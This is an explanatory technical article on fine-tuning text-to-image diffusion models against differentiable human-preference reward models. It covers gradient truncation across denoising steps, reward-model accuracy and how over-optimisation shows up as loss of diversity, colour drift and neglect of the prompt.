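# Over-optimisation of diffusion models against differentiable reward models, and the role of late denoising steps

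## Diffusion sampling, reward models and over-optimisation

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce an image matching a written prompt. It learns from captioned images collected on the web, and without further training it imitates them, including the dull and badly composed ones. Developers who want images that people like better can fine-tune it against a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score images. If the score is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how it changes with each pixel, developers can use its gradient to adjust the diffusion model's weights towards higher-scoring images. This method, called direct reward fine-tuning, works quickly, but if it runs too long, the score keeps rising while people like the images less.

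### The denoising chain

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling images. Take a clean image x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

The numbers α_t and σ_t depend only on the noise level t. In the notation of Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, σ_t = √(1 − α_t²) and σ_t grows with t, so that x_T, at the highest level, is practically pure noise. The network, written ε_θ with θ for its weights, receives x_t, the level t and the prompt c, and has to guess ε. Its loss is the squared distance between the guess and the noise that went in. (In Stable Diffusion, the open model that Clark and colleagues fine-tuned, x_0 is a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. The formulas stay the same.)

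A network that can guess the noise can also guess the picture. Solve the mixing formula for x_0 and put the guess in place of the true noise:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / α_t

This is the one-step prediction, an estimate of the finished image that takes a single call of the network. How good it is depends heavily on t. Subtracting the true image gives

x̂_0 − x_0 = (σ_t / α_t)(ε − ε_θ)

so any error in the noise estimate comes back multiplied by σ_t / α_t. At α_t = 0.1 the multiplier is about 10; at α_t = 0.995 it is about 0.1. Squared-error training also pulls the network towards the average of all the images that might lie under the noise, and when the noise is heavy that average is a blur.

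Generation runs the other way, from x_T down to x_0. Each denoising step computes x̂_0 and then mixes it with the estimated noise again, at the next lower level:

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

That is DDIM, a deterministic sampler, which Clark and colleagues ran for 50 steps per image.

Newer models use a variant known as flow matching. One of them is FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs that Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, took as their base. Here t runs from 0 to 1 and the mixture follows a straight line:

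x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε

The network estimates the velocity v = ε − x_0, which points from the image to the noise. A denoising step of size Δ subtracts Δ·v_θ from the current state, and the one-step prediction is x̂_0 = x_t − t·v_θ(x_t, c, t). According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the appeal is that a more direct path from noise to data should make training and sampling faster. Most reasoning about one-step predictions carries over between the two families because both use the same mixing formula, here with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t.

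Fine-tuning does not have to update all of θ. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W_0 and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, BA, so that a layer computes W_0x + BAx. Clark and colleagues train only A and B, which saves memory and lets them adjust the strength of the effect afterwards by rescaling BA.

### Early and late steps

Early steps come at the start of generation, when the image is mostly noise, and late steps come at the end, when it is nearly clean. For example, a flow-matching sampler with 25 evenly spaced steps starts from pure noise at t = 1. After five steps, t is 0.8 and the state is one fifth image and four fifths noise. After twenty, t is 0.2 and the state is four fifths image and one fifth noise. Here, steps 1 to 5 are early and steps 21 to 25 are late, and the last step starts at t = 0.04.

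Step numbers are easy to misread because t counts down as generation moves forward, so a late step has a small t. Papers differ in which way they count, and occasionally one paper does both. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes training on steps 30 to 40 of a 40-step chain, counting from the start, but its experimental settings list the same steps as 1 to 10, counting from the end.

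Shen and colleagues describe the early denoising steps as setting the large-scale structure of the picture and the late ones as refining texture and colour. This affects the reward scores of one-step predictions, which Xu and colleagues measured along the 40-step chain. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low, whatever picture it later became. Between steps 15 and 30, the better ones began to stand out, and only after step 30 did the scores generally separate good generations from bad. The earlier scores were less informative partly because the predictions were blurry and partly because the reward model had learned only from people's judgements of finished images.

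### How reward models learn from human choices

The usual starting point for a reward model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has separate encoders that turn a text and an image into vectors, and the dot product of the two vectors measures how well the text and image match. This score only weakly predicts which images people prefer. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, tested a large CLIP model on pairs of images that people had compared. It gave the preferred image the higher score 65.1% of the time on their own data and 57.1% on ImageReward's, compared with 50% for random guessing.

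The remedy is to fine-tune CLIP on the comparisons themselves. A person looks at two images made for the same prompt and picks one. The score of image x for prompt c is

s(c, x) = E_text(c) · E_image(x) / τ

with τ a learned constant, and the model turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(x_1 beats x_2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2)))

If x_1 scores 1 point higher than the other image, its predicted chance of being chosen is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. The loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the image the person chose, so training raises that image's score relative to the other's.

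This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of images for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change the loss, so a single score means little by itself. The loss also has no term for images unlike those in the comparisons. The network still scores such images, but no human choice has constrained those scores.

HPSv2, by Wu and colleagues, takes an image and its prompt as input. To build it, they fine-tuned the upper layers of a CLIP model on Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2). The dataset contains 798,090 choices that 57 contractors made among about 434,000 images, which came from nine generators and a collection of real photographs. In the training set, a single annotator ranked each group of four images, so each label reflects one person's opinion.

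PickScore has the same inputs and almost the same loss. Its data came from volunteers using a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built for *Pick-a-Pic*. The volunteers typed their own prompts and picked the better of two images or declared a tie. The training set has 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. For a tie, the target is split evenly between the two images.

ImageReward also takes an image and a prompt as input, but Xu and colleagues built it on BLIP, another vision-language network, and let image and text features interact before a small output network produces the score. Annotators from a data-labelling company ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 comparison pairs. This dataset is small for a large network, and the model overfitted so quickly that Xu and colleagues froze 70% of the transformer layers.

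Unlike the other reward models, the LAION aesthetic predictor (2022) takes only the image as input, so it does not penalise an attractive image for failing to match the prompt. It uses a small network on top of CLIP's image features to output a rating from 1 to 10. Its training data are absolute ratings rather than choices, drawn from AVA, a set of rated photographs, and Simulacra, a set of rated generated images.

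All four date from 2022 or 2023. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, and introduced HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons that includes images from FLUX.1-dev and other recent generators. It also tested the older models on several test sets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each score agrees with the human label. The last row gives the best available figure for how often one person correctly predicts another's choice.

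| | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward test set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| One person | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 | – |

Kirstain and colleagues award half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie. Random guessing scores 56.8% under this rule, the same as the aesthetic predictor scores on Pick-a-Pic.

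The last column should worry anyone fine-tuning a current model, because the four older scores fall to between 59% and 66% on images from newer generators. Newer training data alone does not fix this. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP network under the same conditions as HPSv3, it reached only 63.5% on HPDv3.

### How far people agree

Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, because people disagree about which pictures are better. Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2, but neither figure matches its source. Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% ± 5.6 points agreement between two annotators. The 65.7% is HPSv2's accuracy on ImageReward's test set. It appears two rows below the human figure in a table by Wu and colleagues, so Shen and colleagues appear to have read the wrong row.

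The discrepancy is larger for HPDv2, and it matters more. Wu and colleagues report that two people agree 78.1% of the time. The closest figure to 59.7% is the average "convergence" of 59.9% that Ma and colleagues give for HPDv2. The 78.1% and 59.9% figures are unlikely to both be the rate at which two people agree on the same data. The 78.1% figure is safer because Wu and colleagues collected the choices and explicitly compared one person with another.

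It is also an average over pairs that vary widely in difficulty. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The lower rate is about the same as in ImageReward's data, which consists entirely of Stable Diffusion images. Fine-tuning mostly needs these harder judgements, between two decent images from closely related models.

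Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be. If a share m of annotators prefers the more popular image of a pair, two random annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², while a perfect model, which always picks the popular image, matches a random annotator with probability m. For ImageReward, where average agreement is 65.3%, a perfect model would score between 65.3% and 78%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. For HPDv2 the range is 78% to 87%. HPSv2's accuracy of 83.3% is well inside its range, and ImageReward's 65.1% is at the bottom edge of its own. I would not rely heavily on ImageReward's figure, because it is based on 778 pairs from 40 prompts, and in the same analysis a single annotator agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time, which is oddly less often than with another individual.

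A model trained on noisy choices can still beat the individuals who made them, as Wu and colleagues point out, because the quirks of many annotators average out. PickScore's 70.5% against 68.0% for human judges is a modest example. The test has 500 examples, which leaves an uncertainty of about two points, and the human judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers who did not know what the user had in mind. Some of the disagreement between annotators is taste rather than carelessness, and averaging removes that too. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats the disagreement as taste and fits separate rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices, whereas a single reward model gives an image the same score for every user.

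Disagreement between raters also limits how large a score gap the data can justify. If 65 people in 100 prefer the first image, the reward model's loss is smallest when the gap is 0.62. If 93 prefer it, the loss is smallest when the gap is 2.6. Fine-tuning has no such target, so it pushes the score up for as long as it runs.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Two quantities need separate names. The proxy reward r(x, c) is the number that the reward model computes. The true preference r*(x, c) is how much people would in fact like image x for prompt c, averaged over the people whose taste matters. Nobody can compute r*, and the only way to estimate it is to ask people. The difference between the two is the reward model's error, e = r − r*, so the average that fine-tuning maximises splits in two:

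E[r] = E[r*] + E[e]

Training can raise the left side through either term. Over-optimisation is continuing to train after increases in r stop bringing increases in r*. Reward hacking is raising r through e, by finding images that the reward model overrates. The literature often uses the two names interchangeably. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking by its outcome, as optimising an imperfect proxy until performance on the true objective gets worse. Uehara and colleagues use "overoptimization" for cases where a fine-tuned model produces samples outside the reward model's training data, where the learned reward can be high while the actual reward is low.

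Errors in a reward model are harmful only if they vary with something the generator can change, because an error that is the same for every image shifts all scores equally. Hong and colleagues measured one such error. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as duplicated limbs or warped objects, and checked which image scored higher. HPS preferred the clean image in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward preferred it in 68%, counting ties as half, and the aesthetic predictor in 42%. A generator that starts drawing extra limbs would therefore lose little reward under HPS and might even gain some under the aesthetic predictor.

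Clark and colleagues found a different failure when they trained against the aesthetic predictor with 45 animal names as prompts. The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it fits the definition awkwardly because r and r* both score images one at a time. Someone who asks for ten pictures of a cat wants ten different pictures, and neither function can detect when they are all the same.

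## How the reward gradient reaches the model's weights

Clark and colleagues arrived at those near-identical animals by maximising a single quantity, the average reward of the images that the model generates:

J(θ) = E[r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c)]

Here sample(θ, c, x_T) stands for the whole denoising chain, and the average runs over prompts c and starting noises x_T. One round of training goes like this:

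1. Draw a prompt and a starting noise, and run the sampler down to x_0.
2. Decode x_0 into pixels and score the picture with the reward model.
3. Work out how the score changes with each pixel, then carry this gradient back through the decoder to x_0 and on through the denoising steps to the weights.
4. Shift the weights a little in the direction that raises the score: θ ← θ + ηg, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate.

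Clark and colleagues call this gradient ascent, although the last line of their pseudocode has a minus sign, which would lower the reward. They trained only LoRA weights inside the denoising network. They froze the decoder and the text encoder because training them had not helped in early experiments.

Policy-gradient training also samples and scores images, but it uses only the score, making the sampling steps behind high-scoring images more likely. The pixel gradient carries far more information because it gives a direction of improvement for every pixel. Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports reaching an HPSv2 score in 48 minutes that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same hardware. However,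 the reward has to be differentiable. If it comes from a physics simulation, for example, developers must first train a differentiable substitute, which Uehara and colleagues warn can be hard to build.

### The gradient as a sum over steps

The model uses the same weights at every denoising step, so a change to θ affects the image in T places. Write each step as x_{t−1} = f_t(x_t, θ), with t = T for the first step and t = 1 for the last. The chain rule then gives

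∇_θ r = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (∂r/∂x_0) · J_1 J_2 ⋯ J_{t−1} · (∂f_t/∂θ)

where J_s = ∂x_{s−1}/∂x_s is a Jacobian, the matrix of how each number in a step's output changes with each number in its input. A term is easiest to read from right to left. The factor ∂f_t/∂θ is the effect of the weights on the output of step t. The Jacobians carry that effect through the t − 1 steps that remain, and ∂r/∂x_0, which includes the decoder, turns it into a change of score. The term for the last step contains no Jacobians at all, and in a 50-step chain the term for the first step contains 49. (Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, print the same sum with one Jacobian too many in each term, apparently an indexing slip.)

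For the DDIM sampler each Jacobian has two parts:

J_t = (α_{t−1}/α_t) I + b_t · ∂ε_θ/∂x_t, with b_t = σ_{t−1} − σ_t α_{t−1}/α_t

The first part copies the state forward with a slight magnification. Over several steps these magnifications multiply to 1/α_{t−1}, because the intermediate α's cancel and α_0 = 1. If α_{t−1} is 0.1, the product is 10, however many steps lie in between. The second part goes through the network, and nothing limits its product in the same way. Clark and colleagues also sample with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two outputs. With their guidance weight of 7.5, every step includes 7.5 times the difference between the two network Jacobians, which is a plausible source of further growth.

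A small example shows what a long product does. Suppose that each step magnifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.2.

| Denoising step | Jacobians in its term | Magnification |
|---|---|---|
| last (t = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| t = 5 | 4 | 2.1 |
| t = 10 | 9 | 5.2 |
| t = 30 | 29 | 198 |
| first (t = 50) | 49 | 7,584 |

If the terms in the table were otherwise equal and pointed the same way, the first ten steps would supply 84% of the total gradient and the last ten less than 0.1%. With a factor of 0.9 instead, the first step's term would shrink to 0.006 of its size. Real Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others, and the directions they keep stretching come to dominate the product.

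Measurements on real models are consistent with this. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's norm (its length) explodes as they backpropagate through more steps. In *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) found the same on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different sampler, where the norm of the LoRA gradient climbed rapidly once 15 or more steps were involved.

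### The memory bill

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values that every layer computed on the forward pass, for every denoising step the gradient crosses. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of memory for a single image, so a chain of 50 steps would take about 1 TB. Training 800,000 LoRA weights instead of the model's 800 million halved that. Adding gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few values on the forward pass and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, brought it down to 15 GB. Clark and colleagues also use checkpointing, storing only the noisy latent that enters each step.

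Checkpointing saves memory but takes more time. A 50-step chain requires 50 network calls to generate the image, about 50 more to recompute the discarded values, and 50 backward passes. If the gradient passes through only the last denoising step, one backward pass is enough, and it uses so little memory that Clark and colleagues drop checkpointing. Uehara and colleagues also suggest gradient accumulation, which allows a large batch size by processing the batch in pieces but doesn't shorten the chain for each image.

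By the end of 2023, memory no longer ruled out full backpropagation, at least for a model the size of Stable Diffusion, but it still matters for larger models. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes the memory needed for the full chain as prohibitive at scale. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which applies direct reward fine-tuning to video, peak memory rises from 56 GB with one step to 75 GB with four.

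### Where each method cuts the gradient

The obvious way to make this gradient easier to compute is to drop terms from the sum. A stop-gradient on x_K leaves the forward pass unchanged but removes every term with t > K, including those with the longest products. Clark and colleagues noticed that several methods follow from this operation, and wrote them as a single algorithm with two settings: the step where the stop-gradient is applied and the image that the reward model scores. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, is not in their pseudocode but fits the same scheme.

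| Method | Steps that receive gradient | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one late step, chosen at random | the one-step prediction from that step |
| DRaFT | all T | the finished image |
| DRaFT-K | the last K | the finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | the last, with several noise samples | the finished image and re-denoised copies of it |
| AlignProp | the last K, with K random | the finished image |

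ReFL (reward feedback learning) came first, in the same 2023 paper as the ImageReward model. Xu and colleagues run the chain without recording gradients until they reach a random step among the last ten of 40. At that step they record gradients, predict the final image with a single network call, and score the prediction. The gradient passes through only that call, so the sum has one term and no Jacobians. To prevent rapid overfitting, they scale the reward loss by 0.001 and add the ordinary denoising loss on captioned images from the web, with 64 examples for each loss per batch. In their human evaluation, raters preferred the fine-tuned model to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts.

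DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) backpropagates the reward gradient through every denoising step, while DRaFT-K does so only through the last K steps. *Reward Score Matching* states formally that the reward gives no direct guidance to earlier steps in DRaFT-K. Those steps still change because all steps share the same weights, and Clark and colleagues confirmed this by switching the LoRA weights on and off partway through sampling.

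DRaFT-LV ("low variance") gets a good estimate of the last-step gradient with less computation. After generating x_0, Clark and colleagues treat it as a constant, add a little fresh noise to get x_1 = α_1 x_0 + σ_1 ε, denoise it again in one call, and score the result. They do this n times and add the gradients to the original one. Generating the image already took 50 calls, so a few more add little computation. With n = 2, training was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more computation. They also tried to avoid the extra reward evaluations by reusing one pixel gradient for every noisy copy, but training was unstable and the model did not learn effectively, possibly because the pixel gradient differs too much between the original image and its copies.

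AlignProp draws K afresh for each update, uniformly between 0 and 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried the full chain, but within two epochs the model was producing the same image for every prompt. Truncating at a fixed K would avoid this but would bias training towards short-range effects, so they randomised K to reduce the bias. The average update still favours the late steps, because their formula has no weights to compensate for how often each step is reached. Nearly every update reaches the last step, about half reach the middle of the chain, and only about one in fifty reaches the first.

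### Which cut raises the reward most

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023. They sampled with 50 DDIM steps, trained on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates with a batch size of 16, and scored the results with HPSv2 on four sets of test prompts.

| Method | Mean HPSv2 score | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2695 | – |
| DRaFT, K = 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |
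| DRaFT, K = 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
| DRaFT, K = 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
| DRaFT, K = 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| DRaFT, K = 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 | 0.0732 |

The full chain used the most computation and gained less than half as much as K = 1. The aesthetic predictor gave a similar pattern, with performance falling as K rose above 10. The differences at the top of the table are too small to support firm conclusions, since the table has one figure per method and no measure of spread. K = 5 beat K = 1, and the argument for K = 1 is that it gained the most reward for the computation used.

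These numbers measure reward, not image quality, because HPSv2 was both the training signal and the evaluation metric. Among the models without reward fine-tuning that Clark and colleagues list, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 scores highest, at 0.2786, which is 0.0091 above Stable Diffusion 1.4. DRaFT-LV's gain is about nine times as large, but its images are probably not better by a similar margin. Clark and colleagues describe their DRaFT-1 samples for HPSv2 as overfit to the reward, with less diversity and less photorealism. The ablation therefore shows which gradient raises the score most effectively, and a method can do well on it by over-optimising faster.

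This table also conflicts with the ReFL paper, and the conflict is unexplained. At the last step the one-step prediction is the finished image, so ReFL restricted to that step is the same algorithm as DRaFT-1. Xu and colleagues reported that training this way was "very unstable" and gave bad results, so they picked a random late step instead. Clark and colleagues found DRaFT-1 slightly better than ReFL. The set-ups differ in several ways. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned in half precision against ImageReward, while Clark and colleagues trained LoRA weights in full precision against HPSv2. "Bad" may also refer to how the images looked, and a higher HPSv2 score would not show that they looked better.

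### Why the exact gradient trained worse

Truncated gradients reached higher rewards than the full-chain gradient from the same number of updates, even though the full-chain gradient is the true derivative of the reward and every truncated version is biased. Clark and colleagues suspected that the exploding gradient norms were the cause and tested this with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a limit c to length c without changing its direction. They trained on PickScore and varied c from 0.001 to 1,000. With K = 50, the tightest limit improved training substantially and the loosest hindered it. With K = 1, the limit made almost no difference.

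This is the pattern to expect if a few very large gradients disrupt long-chain training. The optimiser, AdamW, already divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking all gradients equally changes little. Clipping helps when gradient size varies greatly from batch to batch, because it keeps one very large gradient from outweighing the rest.

Clipping did not close the whole gap, though. One likely reason is that it cannot change the balance between steps. In the example with a factor of 1.2, the ten earliest steps supply 84% of the gradient both before and after clipping.

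The angles between gradients tell a similar story. Clark and colleagues compared the K = 1 gradient with the gradients for larger K, and beyond K = 30 the two were nearly orthogonal. That sounds as though the last step and the full chain disagree about how to improve the image, but there is a duller explanation. Write the longer gradient as

g_K = g_1 + h

where g_1 comes from the last step and h from all the others. In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors almost always meet at close to a right angle. If h is orthogonal to g_1 and ten times as long, the angle between g_1 and g_K is already 84 degrees. So exploding terms from the early steps are enough to produce near-orthogonality.

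Nor does it make the truncated gradient useless. For a small step along g_1, the full reward changes in proportion to

g_1 · g_K = g_1 · g_1 + g_1 · h

and when h is orthogonal to g_1 this is simply the squared length of g_1, which is positive. The reward still goes up. On paper a step of the same length along g_K would raise it faster, but that holds only for very small steps. A huge gradient usually means that the reward changes sharply as the weights move, so a step of practical size can easily overshoot.

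That last part is an inference, as Clark and colleagues say only that explosion "may" cause the difficulty. Wu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. In their set-up, full-chain DRaFT failed to optimise at all. When they blocked the gradient at the input of the denoising network, which removes the second part of each Jacobian and is the central idea of their method, DRTune, the norm stopped exploding and training worked. The late steps therefore worked better because an ordinary optimiser could use their gradient, not because it was more accurate.

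### Evidence for longer gradients

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a similar ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got the opposite ranking. After 100 epochs of training on HPSv2, K = 1 scored 2.91, K = 10 scored 3.14 and AlignProp's random K scored 3.30. These scores appear to be HPSv2 values multiplied by ten, since the base model scores 2.74 on the training prompts. On that scale, Clark and colleagues reached about 3.47 with K = 1. The K = 1 run in the AlignProp paper had evidently achieved only a small part of that gain, so the paper's comparison may reflect only early training, where longer gradients could have an advantage. The comparison also gives each method the same number of epochs, although an epoch of AlignProp takes much more compute than an epoch of K = 1 because it averages 25 backward steps per image.

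Wu and colleagues (2024) instead gave each method the same amount of computation, two hours on four A100 GPUs. On HPS v2.1, a later version of HPSv2 that they report on a scale 100 times larger, the two ReFL variants scored 39.2 and 39.4, DRaFT-LV 39.0, DRaFT-10 37.6 and AlignProp 34.0. DRaFT-10 also ranked fourth and AlignProp last on PickScore and the aesthetic predictor. The AlignProp figure is in some doubt because the paper's pseudocode, read with its own step numbering, trains AlignProp on the early end of the chain, whereas Wu and colleagues write that it favours the late end. If the experiment followed the pseudocode as printed, it tested a different method from the one described in the text.

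The two teams that tried the full chain in 2023 also disagree about what goes wrong with it. Prabhudesai and colleagues regard the collapse within two epochs as over-optimisation, which implies that the reward went too high. In the DRaFT ablation, however, the full chain had the lowest reward of any fine-tuned model. Both teams could be right about their own runs, but the AlignProp ablation has no row for the full chain, so its reward when it collapsed is unknown. Exploding gradients could also explain the collapse. The AlignProp learning rate was 0.001, five times what Clark and colleagues used in their large runs, and a few oversized updates can damage a model without raising its reward much.

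The best evidence for AlignProp comes from human evaluation. Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 responses per question on images from models trained with HPSv2. People preferred AlignProp to ReFL in 71.2% of comparisons for image quality and 65.0% for consistency with the prompt. They judged the images directly, rather than by reward scores, and favoured the method whose gradient reaches further back through the denoising chain. However, the two methods also differ in their samplers and in how much of the chain they run during training, so the result cannot isolate the effect of where the gradient is cut off.

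Newer evidence from video suggests that backpropagating through a few steps works better than through one. In *Diffusion-DRF*, using two steps instead of one raises the overall score by 1.20 points, from 53.16. A third step adds 0.69 and a fourth adds 0.33, which is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. This is consistent with the DRaFT table, where K = 5 did slightly better than K = 1, and neither result gives a reason to backpropagate through the whole chain.

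### How training settled on the late steps

For methods that finish the image before scoring it, memory or recomputation and the risk of gradient explosion both grow with the trained step's distance from the end. To reach the twentieth step from the end, the gradient has to pass through the nineteen steps after it. Each of those steps requires memory or recomputation and adds a Jacobian to the product. Training only the last few steps avoids most of this computation and memory use, as well as most of the gradient explosion.

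ReFL has neither problem. It backpropagates through only one call, whichever step that call is at, and training on an early step would take less compute than training on a late one because sampling could stop sooner. ReFL is confined to the end of the chain because the score of its one-step prediction becomes informative only after about step 30 of 40. Much earlier, the prediction is blurry, and the gradient would improve the score of that blurry image.

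Memory use, exploding gradients and poor one-step predictions thus each pushed training towards the late steps. Avoiding one of these problems tends to cause another. Finishing the image gives the reward model a clean image to score but requires a long chain of denoising steps, while skipping the chain gives it a blurry one. Wu and colleagues (2024) call the conflict between reaching early steps and keeping training efficient the "depth-efficiency dilemma". These problems are unrelated to whether the late steps are the right place to apply a preference score. *ShortFT* (2025) argues that training only the late steps is not enough, because truncation leaves the early steps without direct supervision and so weakens the match between image and prompt.

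Several later methods try to shorten or avoid the product of Jacobians instead of giving up the early steps. *ShortFT* uses a few-step diffusion model as a shortcut through the original chain, so the gradient can cross the whole shortened chain. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes Adjoint Matching (2025) as carrying the reward gradient backwards along the trajectory and using it to build a velocity target, which the model then learns by regression.

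Dou and colleagues drop the product altogether. With N equal steps, the finished image is the starting noise minus the average of all the network's outputs:

x_0 = x_N − (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} u_θ(x_i, i/N)

where u_θ is the velocity computed from the network's output. Each output therefore enters the image directly, as well as indirectly through its effect on later calls. Dou and colleagues keep the direct effect of one step and ignore the indirect effects, which amounts to replacing every Jacobian in that step's term with the identity matrix. They report about 90% less computation than full backpropagation, with results that are often better. The approximation works at any step, so an early step costs no more to backpropagate through than a late one.

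## What over-optimised images look like and how the damage is measured

The training reward alone cannot reveal over-optimisation, whichever denoising steps receive the gradient. Detecting it requires a second measurement, such as another reward model, a measure of variety, or human ratings. Each of these misses some kinds of damage, so it helps to separate the kinds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of image and video generators into visual and structural degradation, mode collapse, and capability trade-offs such as ignoring parts of the prompt. Visual and structural degradation covers both garish colours and extra limbs, which are better treated separately because a reward model that penalises one may not penalise the other.

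### Loss of diversity

The near-identical animals that Clark and colleagues got from the aesthetic predictor are an extreme case, and milder losses of variety are easier to overlook. Wang and colleagues also list cruder outcomes, including blank images and motionless video clips. They cite a theoretical argument that maximising reward alone pushes a generator towards a single output.

The usual way to measure diversity is to generate n images for one prompt from different starting noises and average the distance between them:

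D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)

A fall in D relative to the original model means the images have become more alike. The distance d can be LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them rather than by their raw pixels.

D ignores image quality. Pictures of random noise would score well, and a model that merely stopped producing deformed images might score worse. Clark and colleagues had this problem when they added a similar term to the aesthetic reward, rewarding the model for differences between images in the same training batch. They tried both LPIPS and plain Euclidean distance, and neither worked satisfactorily. A large weight on LPIPS made the images differ more, but they were overly stylised and had lower aesthetic scores. Another attempt used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the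 aesthetic predictor, but the images still collapsed at a dropout rate of 95%.

### Drift in style

In a style drift, images for every prompt shift in the same direction, such as towards stronger colours or glossier surfaces. The direction depends on the reward model. Clark and colleagues trained on the same 45 animal prompts with three different rewards and got three visibly different styles.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo by backpropagating the reward gradient through its last two denoising steps. They collected images from training runs that were breaking down and described the typical damage for each reward. The table combines their descriptions with those from other teams.

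| Reward model | Reported effect on images | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | reddish tones | Shen and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | more colour, less photorealism | Clark and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | over-saturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes | Ba and colleagues |
| PickScore | purple images, smooth surfaces | Shen and colleagues |
| ImageReward | overexposed areas | Shen and colleagues |
| CLIP | pixelated texture, lost detail | Ba and colleagues |

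The evidence for these biases is uneven. Several teams independently report that HPSv2 leads to strong colours, but the claims about red, purple and overexposure come from a single sentence in which Shen and colleagues call them "known biases" without giving a measurement. Shifting the hue or brightness of a set of images and scoring them again would be an easy way to test these claims.

The reports also seem to disagree about detail. Clark and colleagues found that training on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor made images more detailed, whereas Shen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that popular reward models give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. Both findings could be right if they refer to different kinds of detail. A portrait can gain jewellery, embroidery and a busy background while the skin loses visible pores. The starting models also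 differ. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is much older than FLUX.1-dev and had more room to gain detail.

### Neglect of the prompt

The same mixed-reward model sometimes produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Clark and colleagues call this over-generalisation. It happened even though PickScore and HPSv2 both take the prompt into account, probably because extra detail raised the score on most training prompts and the model added it for the rest too.

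Fine-tuning can also improve prompt matching. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the original Stable Diffusion drew what the prompt described less than half the time, while the fine-tuned model almost always did. A model can therefore get better at including the right objects while getting worse at following instructions about style, and an average alignment score would not show the two changes separately.

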